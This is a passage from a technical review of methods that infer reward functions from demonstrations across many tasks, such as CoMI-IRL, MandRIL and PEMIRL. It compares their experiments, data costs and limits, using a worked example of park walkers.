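The number of strategies FLAIR learns depends on the order in which the walkers arrive. If walkers with dry rates of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.7 arrive in that order, two strategies are enough, because the third walker is a mixture of the first two. If the 0.7 walker arrives first, neither of the others is a mixture of the walkers before it, and FLAIR needs three strategies. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that unrepresentative early demonstrations can also bias the shared task reward. They suggest training on a varied set before deployment, or letting new strategies replace the explanations of earlier demonstrations.

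They also warn of forgetting. Adversarial training keeps changing the reward functions, so one that was right for an early user may become less accurate as later users arrive. DPM-BIRL's transfer rule avoids this by leaving the old clusters unchanged, but this also prevents it from correcting them.

### New clusters for robots

Bayesian rules for creating new clusters are hard to apply to robots with continuous movements. Mone and colleagues estimated that one such method, combined with a neural reward function, would take about 50 hours for one round of sampling on 30,000 recorded steps. Their method, CoMI-IRL, took about two hours in total. A version of the Bayesian method that needed less computation and did no planning had a clustering score of zero on four of five tasks.

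CoMI-IRL can add clusters after its first training. It retrains its neural network on the old and new trajectories, with a penalty for moving the old ones in the learned space. It then clusters the old trajectories again, aiming for the same number of clusters as before, and measures how far each new trajectory is from the centre of the nearest cluster. New trajectories beyond a threshold distance become candidates for new clusters. The old clusters keep their reward functions, and a separate run of IRL learns one for each new cluster.

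Mone and colleagues trained the method with some behaviours missing, then added them. In Reacher and Pusher, it found the right number of clusters. In Hopper and HalfCheetah, it found too many, but this did little harm to the policies. In the walking task, it split the new behaviour into a large and a small cluster, and the policy from the small cluster made the results less consistent.

The added trajectories all came from the missing behaviours, so the experiment doesn't measure how often CoMI-IRL would mistake a familiar behaviour for a new one. That risk seems real, because many of a group's own members might fall outside its threshold. The published rule sets each group's radius slightly beyond 95% of its members, but then multiplies it by 0.05 or 0.1 to get the threshold. The paper mentions an alternative threshold based on the distances of known trajectories.

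CoMI-IRL is also unsuited to learning a new reward function from a single demonstration. A new cluster needs at least five trajectories, or 2% of the data if that is more, and the experiments used 100 demonstrations of each behaviour. Learning each new reward function then takes 250,000 steps of simulated practice, or 1.5 million in the walking task, and does not use the reward functions of existing clusters. Mone and colleagues suggest that future work could use the relationships between clusters, since several clusters in Reacher shared a goal.

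*Efficient Sensorimotor Learning for Open-world Robot Manipulation* (2025) describes LOTUS, which applies the same idea to robot skills. LOTUS cuts demonstrations into segments. As new tasks arrive, it adds each segment to an existing group or starts a new one based on the silhouette value, which compares a segment's similarity to its own group with its similarity to the nearest other group. LOTUS then uses each group to train a policy for one skill, such as a particular movement, but it does not infer the reward function behind the demonstrations.

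Mendez, Shivkumar and Eaton (2018), in *Lifelong Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, do infer reward functions, and they address the weakness that DPM-BIRL and CoMI-IRL share. Their learner receives tasks one at a time and reuses knowledge from earlier ones, which is meant to reduce the number of demonstrations each new task needs.

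## Learning what the reward functions have in common

Clustering methods can't use what they learn about one group's reward function to infer another's. Other methods, including the lifelong learner of Mendez and colleagues, learn from many tasks what reward functions tend to look like, and then use that to infer a new one from a few demonstrations.

Suppose past walkers' preferences for dry shoes follow a normal distribution with mean 1.4 and standard deviation 0.5. A new walker takes two dry branches and three wet ones. From this walk alone, the maximum-likelihood preference is −0.41, which would mean the walker likes puddles. With the distribution of past walkers as a prior, the most probable preference is 0.99. If the walker had instead taken five dry branches, the maximum-likelihood estimate would be infinite, but the estimate with the prior would be 1.61. The prior matters less as the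 walker takes more walks.

If the algorithm learns the mean and spread from the walkers, the distribution is a *shared prior*. Estimating these two numbers takes less information than estimating a mixture. Walks with two forks are enough to estimate a normal prior, but not to identify separate groups.

### A distribution over distributions

Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf (2011), in *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out an early version of this idea. Their demonstrations can come from one person doing different tasks, or from several people who do the same task with different preferences. The model generates them in three stages:

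1. Draw a distribution over reward functions from a fixed "hyperprior", which is a distribution over such distributions.
2. For each demonstration, draw a reward function from that distribution, and draw a reliability $\beta$ from a second distribution that all the demonstrations share.
3. Generate the choices with a Boltzmann policy.

The algorithm infers reward functions from the choices in the demonstrations. Each demonstration has its own reward function, so the algorithm doesn't have to group the demonstrations, and nobody has to choose the number of groups, $K$. Because the reward functions share a distribution, each demonstration still helps the algorithm infer the reward functions of the others.

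The simplest inference algorithm draws a shared distribution and a reward function for every task, then weights the whole draw by how well it explains all the demonstrations. The share of useful draws shrinks quickly as demonstrations are added. If a random reward function has a one in ten chance of explaining one demonstration well, only one draw in $10^{20}$ explains 20 demonstrations well. A Metropolis-Hastings sampler did slightly better in the researchers' tests, but Gleave and Habryka describe the inference problem as intractable even for moderately sized finite environments.

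Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf tested the model on small random environments, with one 50-step demonstration per task, and compared it with their earlier model, which assumes a single reward function. As they added tasks, the new model's policies lost less reward, while the earlier model's slowly got worse. More tasks improved the new model's estimate of the shared distribution, but the earlier model had to fit one reward function to more conflicting behaviour. The test favoured the new model because they generated the tasks from the same kind of hierarchy it assumes.

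They also proposed a version without the Boltzmann policy. It puts a prior on how much reward the demonstrator's policy loses compared with the best policy, and gives more weight to reward functions under which the observed behaviour loses little. In a five-state chain with plenty of data, this version consistently beat plain imitation. The simple sampler for the Boltzmann version converged slowly.

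### Pulling the weights towards their mean

Gleave and Habryka replace the sampling with a penalty. For each task $i$, their method looks for the reward weights that maximize

$$\sum_j \log P(\xi_{ij} \mid \theta_i) - \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\lVert \theta_i - \bar\theta \rVert^2$$

where $\xi_{ij}$ is the $j$-th trajectory for the task and $\bar\theta$ is the mean of the current weights across all tasks. (The published formula adds the penalty, but the gradient printed with it has the sign shown here.) Maximizing this expression is the same as finding the most probable weights under a normal prior with mean $\bar\theta$ and variance $1/\lambda$. The prior in the park example, with a standard deviation of 0.5, corresponds to $\lambda = 4$. The penalty adds almost no computation to ordinary IRL.

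The test used the 9×9 grid described earlier. Reward functions A, B and A+B differ only in the rewards they give for gold and silver, so most of what the method learns from two of them also applies to the third. After two trajectories of the target task, the method had found a near-optimal policy in all five runs. The best run needed only one trajectory, while single-task IRL needed at least 50.

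The method also had 1,000 labelled trajectories for each of the other two reward functions, but without any target trajectories it failed on both A and B. The one or two target trajectories therefore supplied information about gold and silver that the method needed and could not get from the other tasks.

Of the three values of $\lambda$ that Gleave and Habryka tried, 0.1 worked best. With few trajectories, results varied widely between runs at both 0.01 and 1. At 0.01, the prior was probably too weak to help. They suspect that the strongest penalty, at 1, made the method too sensitive to the trajectories from the other tasks. With 20 target trajectories, all three values gave near-optimal policies.

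A normal prior suits people whose tastes vary around a common average, but it is less suitable when the intentions are few and distinct. With equal numbers of careful and hurried walkers, preferences are either 1.4 or −1.4, so their mean is 0 and their standard deviation is 1.4. After a new walk with four dry branches and one wet one, a normal prior with this mean and standard deviation gives an estimated preference of 0.89. A mixture of the two known intentions gives the careful one a probability of 64/65 and an average preference of 1.36, much closer to a careful walker's true 1.4. But if the new walker's true preference is 3, the mixture's estimate cannot exceed 1.4, while the estimate under the normal prior can approach 3 as walks accumulate.

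### A neural version that failed

The penalty doesn't transfer well to neural networks, because some of a network's parameters affect its output far more than others. Gleave and Habryka therefore tried meta-learning, which trains a model on many tasks so that it can learn a new one from few examples. Their algorithm picks a task, runs a few steps of adversarial IRL from a common starting point $\phi$, and moves $\phi$ part of the way towards the result. After many tasks, $\phi$ should be close to a good reward network for any of them.

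They tested this on a simulated car between two mountains, each with a flag on top. The reward was 100 points for reaching the correct flag and −100 for reaching the wrong one. When the correct flag was always on the same side, the method found near-optimal policies, but so did ordinary adversarial IRL from a single trajectory, which left nothing for meta-learning to improve.

When the correct flag changed sides at random and only its colour identified it, ordinary adversarial IRL was unreliable even with 100 trajectories, and the meta-learned version failed too. Meta-learning can only improve the starting point if the IRL steps that follow it make progress. Gleave and Habryka attribute the failure to the expert sometimes going left and sometimes right. They also found that a learned reward network often worked only for the policy trained alongside it, and that a new policy trained on the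 same network usually failed.

### Learning a starting point

Xu, Ratner and colleagues (2019), in *Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also learn a starting point for a reward network, but they directly optimize how well the network performs after adapting to a task. Their method, MandRIL, splits each training task's demonstrations into two sets. An inner step adapts the shared parameters $\theta$ to the first set:

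$$\phi_i = \theta - \alpha \nabla_\theta L_i^{\text{train}}(\theta)$$

Here $L$ is the negative log-likelihood of the demonstrations under maximum entropy IRL, and $\alpha$ is a step size. An outer step then changes $\theta$ so that the adapted parameters $\phi_i$ explain the second set better:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \sum_i \nabla_\theta L_i^{\text{test}}(\phi_i)$$

with $\eta$ as the outer step size. Because $\phi_i$ depends on $\theta$, computing the outer gradient requires differentiating through the inner step. That includes working out how a change in the reward would alter the optimal policy, and therefore how often the agent visits each state.

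In the park, let $\theta$ be a single preference for dry branches and let $\alpha$ be 0.5. Starting from $\theta = 0$, one inner step gives a preference of 0.75 for a walk with four dry branches and −0.75 for a walk with four wet branches. Starting from $\theta = 3$, the same walks give 2.62 and 1.12, so the hurried walker still seems to prefer dry branches. Other walks by the hurried walker would be improbable under a preference of 1.12, so the outer step would move $\theta$ down towards 0, which describes neither walker but is a good starting point for learning about either.

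Taking only a few steps from $\theta$ keeps the new reward function's parameters close to $\theta$, much as Gleave and Habryka's penalty keeps weights close to their mean. The two methods are equivalent for a linear model with a quadratic loss, because the inner steps find the most probable parameters under a normal prior centred on $\theta$. Xu and colleagues call this a coarse approximation for neural networks.

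MandRIL was tested on navigation and fetching tasks in simulated houses, where its reward network received first-person images labelled by object type. The method trained on 1,004 tasks and then received five demonstrations of each new task. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Method | Fetching | Navigation | All tasks | All tasks, new houses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MandRIL | 52.3 | 90.7 | 77.3 | 82.6 |
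| IRL from scratch | 42.4 | 87.9 | 65.4 | 76.5 |
| IRL after pooled pretraining | 37.3 | 83.7 | 60.8 | 73.3 |
| MandRIL before adapting | 6.0 | 35.3 | 20.7 | 25.3 |

MandRIL's reported total of 77.3% is hard to reconcile with its separate scores for fetching and navigation. The other three totals in that column imply an even mix of the two tasks, which would give MandRIL about 72%. Its advantage over learning from scratch may therefore be closer to 6 percentage points than to 12, but it still did better on both kinds of task.

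Pooled pretraining, which fits one reward network to all the training tasks at once, did worse than no pretraining. Whether data from other tasks helps therefore depends on how a method uses it. MandRIL's benefit comes from how quickly it adapts, not from starting with a good reward function, as its low scores before adapting show.

The other test, SpriteWorld, used small maps seen from above, each with one goal object and two obstacles, and the task favoured dirt over grass. Each learner received demonstrations on one map and had to apply the reward function it learned to a rearranged map. MandRIL did much better than the alternatives with fewer than ten demonstrations, including on maps with objects absent from training. Learning from scratch caught up at about 20 demonstrations.

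For the 1,000 training tasks in SpriteWorld, the researchers computed the optimal behaviour from the true reward function and stored it. This saves computing time, but during training it also gives the method perfect information about the expert's behaviour, which human recordings couldn't provide. The experiment therefore doesn't show how many human demonstrations the training stage would need. MandRIL also requires known transition probabilities and a finite set of states, because each inner step solves for an optimal policy.

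### Learning a description of the task

MandRIL and Gleave and Habryka's method both need to know which demonstrations belong to the same task. Yu, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Context Variables*, removed this requirement. Their method, PEMIRL, describes each task by a short list of numbers $m$ that it infers from a demonstration. In a maze, $m$ might come to encode the position of the goal. PEMIRL trains three networks:

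- An inference network $q(m \mid \xi)$ converts a trajectory into a distribution over $m$.
- A reward network $f(s,a,m)$ gives the reward for an action in the task that $m$ describes.
- A policy network $\pi(a \mid s,m)$ acts in that task.

In each round, PEMIRL takes unlabelled demonstrations, infers an $m$ for each, and runs the policy for a whole trajectory with each $m$. As in adversarial IRL, the reward network learns to distinguish the demonstrations from the policy's behaviour, and the policy learns to earn the reward. Since $m$ can vary continuously, similar goals can have similar values of $m$, and demonstrations of one goal then help the networks learn about the other.

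However, the reward network could ignore $m$ altogether and learn one average reward function, like the pooled fit in the park. PEMIRL prevents this by rewarding *mutual information*, which measures how much a trajectory reveals about the $m$ that produced it:

$$I(m;\xi) = \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(m \mid \xi) - \log p(m)\big]$$

If the reward function does not depend on $m$, neither do the trajectories, so the mutual information is zero. PEMIRL uses the inference network's $q(m \mid \xi)$ in place of the true probability $p(m \mid \xi)$, which is too hard to compute. In effect, the reward function has to produce behaviour from which the inference network can recover $m$.

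InfoGAIL uses a similar bonus, which penalizes drivers with different destinations for sharing a road. PEMIRL scores whole trajectories instead of single state-action pairs, so if the routes separate later, it avoids much of this problem.

In one test, a point in a maze had to reach a goal on the far side of a barrier, and the goal's position varied between tasks. After one demonstration of a new goal, PEMIRL's policy had an average return of −7.37, compared with −5.21 for the expert. A method that only imitates did slightly better than PEMIRL, at −6.68, so learning a reward function had no advantage while the maze stayed the same.

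The advantage appeared when the researchers changed the environment after the demonstration. In one test, they moved the barrier to the other side of the maze, so copying the demonstrated route no longer worked. In another, they shortened and disabled two legs of a simulated four-legged "ant" that had to walk forwards or backwards.

| Method | Maze with moved barrier | Disabled ant |
|---|---|---|
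| Expert | −5.37 | 331.17 |
| New policy trained on PEMIRL's reward | −9.04 | 152.62 |
| New policy trained on a pooled reward | −29.07 | −76.21 |
| Imitation policy | −28.61 | −27.86 |

In the maze, PEMIRL's reward function closed about 85% of the gap between the pooled reward function and the expert. One reason may be that the reward network has a separate part for potential shaping. That part can hold shaping rewards that suit only the old maze, and the researchers can discard it when they train a new policy.

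Removing the mutual-information term lowered the return in the changed maze from −14.13 to −39.24, so the term matters. But −14.13 is noticeably worse than the −9.04 in the main results. In the same series of experiments, returns ranged from −10.58 to −15.41 depending on how many numbers $m$ contained. All of these beat the alternatives, but a user with unlabelled data would have no true reward function for choosing the best setting.

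The ant experiment had only two tasks, forwards and backwards, so it tested whether PEMIRL could recognise a familiar task and perform it with a damaged body, not whether it could learn a new one. The maze experiment is better evidence for learning new tasks, because its test goals were absent from training.

PEMIRL trained on 100 tasks in the maze and in two robot-arm environments. Yu and colleagues don't report how many demonstrations this training used, so the total amount of data needed to learn from a "single demonstration" is unknown. PEMIRL doesn't need the transition probabilities, but it does need a simulator, and training took about 32 million simulated steps in the maze. Training a policy for a new task in the changed maze took another 5.4 million steps, compared with 4 million when the true reward function was available.

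### Newer approaches

Two recent methods relax different assumptions. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) drop the assumption that people choose according to a Boltzmann policy or any other specified model. They train a network on behaviour for which the reward function is known. One part of the network summarizes a few trajectories from a task, and another uses the summary to predict the reward in any state. Training minimizes the squared difference between predicted and true rewards. For a new task, the network takes trajectories as input and outputs a reward function, with no further IRL or simulation.

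With enough data, minimizing squared error makes the method predict the average reward among training tasks that could have produced the observed behaviour. In the park, if training included equal numbers of careful and hurried walkers, it would predict a preference of 1.36 after four dry branches and one wet one. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues compute the same average from their clusters, but here it comes from known rewards and needs no model of how walkers choose. Schwarzer and colleagues prove that, as data accumulate, the method becomes as accurate as the behaviour allows.

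Such a method could learn that people in a hurry often misjudge which path is faster, or that a pointing gesture indicates a goal. It reached nearly the best possible score on an earlier benchmark of flawed behaviour and did well on simulated robot-arm tasks. But the proof assumes that new people behave like those in training, and someone has to supply true rewards. If two walkers with different preferences behave identically, the method can only return an average of those preferences.

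*Generalize and Guide* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) is about a robot that has to learn one new task from a few demonstrations. The robot also has recordings of related tasks, but can't practise them. The method trains a network to predict whether an action fits the task shown in a given demonstration. The network learns from the related tasks what distinguishes one task's actions from another's. A second network estimates how many steps the robot is from a state that an expert would visit, and the robot gets a bonus for moving closer.

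The bonus has nearly the same form as potential shaping, so it should mainly speed up learning without changing which behaviour is best. Without the bonus, a robot that drops a block early would get little guidance on how to recover. In the experiments, both parts together worked better than either alone.

The method succeeded 81.2% of the time on average across nine navigation and manipulation tasks. The best alternative, an imitation method that takes a demonstration as input, averaged 40.7%. Liu and Zhang also tested PEMIRL, which averaged 11.0%. They attribute this to how much simulated practice its training needs. Every method had a fixed amount of practice, which PEMIRL had to divide among many tasks, while the new method practised only the target task. The other methods also started from a policy that imitated the target demonstrations, which was impossible for PEMIRL because its policy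 depends on $m$. The comparison shows that PEMIRL needs a lot of practice to learn one task, but it is weaker evidence of how good its reward functions would be after full training.

According to the appendix of *Generalize and Guide* (2026), the new method used 2 to 25 demonstrations of the target task, plus 200 for each of 3 to 10 related tasks. These demonstrations were grouped by task, so the method cannot start from an unlabelled collection.

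### What the few demonstrations cost

All these methods can learn a new reward function from fewer demonstrations than single-task IRL, but they need much more data beforehand.

| Method | Labels in training | Training data | Demonstrations of a new task | Environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gleave and Habryka | Grouped by task | 1,000 trajectories for each of 2 tasks | 1 or 2 | Known dynamics |
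| MandRIL | Grouped by task | About 1,000 tasks | 5 in the houses | Known dynamics, finite states |
| PEMIRL | None | 100 tasks (2 for the ant) | 1 | Unknown dynamics, simulator of the tasks |
| Liu and Zhang | Grouped by task | 200 demonstrations for each of 3 to 10 tasks | 2 to 25 | Unknown dynamics, practice on the new task |

Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how many new tasks follow. If preparation takes $D$ demonstrations and reduces the number for each new task from $n$ to $n'$, it pays for itself after

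$$\frac{D}{n - n'}$$

new tasks. In Gleave and Habryka's grid, 2,000 trajectories reduced the requirement from about 50 to 2, so a researcher who collected them only for this purpose would break even after about 42 new reward functions. Learning just the three reward functions in the experiment separately would take about 150 trajectories. The break-even point could be much lower in practice, because the experiment didn't test whether fewer than 1,000 trajectories per related task would have been enough.

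In SpriteWorld, learning from scratch caught up with MandRIL at about 20 demonstrations, so MandRIL saves at most 19 per new task. Even if one demonstration of each of the 1,000 training tasks had been enough, it would take more than 50 new tasks to save as many demonstrations as the training used. With ten demonstrations per training task, it would take more than 500. But if the recordings already exist, as they might for a company with years of driving data, the preparation takes only computing time and perhaps labelling.

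Liu and Zhang also compared the methods when demonstrations of the target task were plentiful. With 200 demonstrations, standard methods averaged 70% on five tasks and the new method averaged 85%. In the appendix, they describe the new method as competitive in this setting but without a clear advantage. For a single task, collecting 200 direct demonstrations may therefore be a reasonable alternative to collecting 2,000 from ten related tasks.

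Adding related tasks doesn't always help. In block stacking, success improved when Liu and Zhang increased the number of related tasks from two to four, but not when they increased it to eight. In a lever-pulling task, extra tasks made almost no difference. A few related tasks may already contain most of what the new task has in common with them.

### When a new task is unlike the old ones

A shared prior reduces the data needed by ruling out reward functions that were rare in training, so it can do harm when the new reward function is one of them. Suppose the park's prior has a mean of 1.4 and a standard deviation of 0.5 because everyone in the training data preferred dry paths. A hurried walker with a true preference of −1.4 then takes five wet branches in a row. The most probable preference is still 0.59, so a learner would recommend the dry path. If the walker takes the wet branch 80%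 of the time, the estimate would become negative only after about 19 forks, or nearly four walks. Without the prior, one walk would usually be enough.

Enough demonstrations will outweigh this prior, unlike the fixed list of clusters in the 2011 transfer rule. But the learner may have only one or two demonstrations, and the prior has the most influence then.

The published tests barely cover this problem. MandRIL's new sprites and houses looked different from those in training, but the tasks were still to reach a goal, avoid obstacles or fetch an object. PEMIRL's new goals lay in the same kind of maze. Both methods explicitly assume that new tasks come from the same distribution as the training tasks. Good results on such tasks show that a method can fill in a familiar pattern from little data. A more informative test would reverse something all the training tasks had in common, for instance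 by rewarding collisions, and count how many demonstrations the method needs to learn the change.

### Combining a shared prior with clusters

Most of these methods avoid the main difficulty of unlabelled data by assuming that someone has already grouped the demonstrations. EM could do the grouping. In its M step, each cluster's weights could maximize

$$\sum_i z_{ik}\log P(\xi_i \mid \theta_k) - \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\lVert\theta_k-\bar\theta\rVert^2$$

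which adds Gleave and Habryka's penalty to the weighted IRL problem. A small cluster would then borrow from the large ones. If two examples of a rare intention were enough instead of 50, a researcher could be 95% sure of having them for an intention with a 2% share after about 240 trajectories, instead of about 3,100.

That saving depends on knowing which two trajectories are the rare ones. The penalty doesn't make short trajectories more distinctive, and it can make clusters harder to separate because it pulls their weights together. Suppose the park has equal numbers of walkers with dry rates of 0.9 and 0.5, and $\lambda = 4$. With fewer than about ten five-fork walks, EM would tend to merge the two clusters, even if it started near the merged solution with a small difference between them. With more walks, the data outweigh the penalty and the difference grows.

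PEMIRL doesn't use explicit groups, but it still has to learn from the data which differences between trajectories to encode in $m$. An intention behind 2% of the demonstrations contributes only about 2% of the training signal, so the networks could model the common intentions well and treat demonstrations of the rare one as poor examples of another. The maze experiments had 100 goals of the same kind, so they don't show how PEMIRL handles a rare intention that is unlike the rest.
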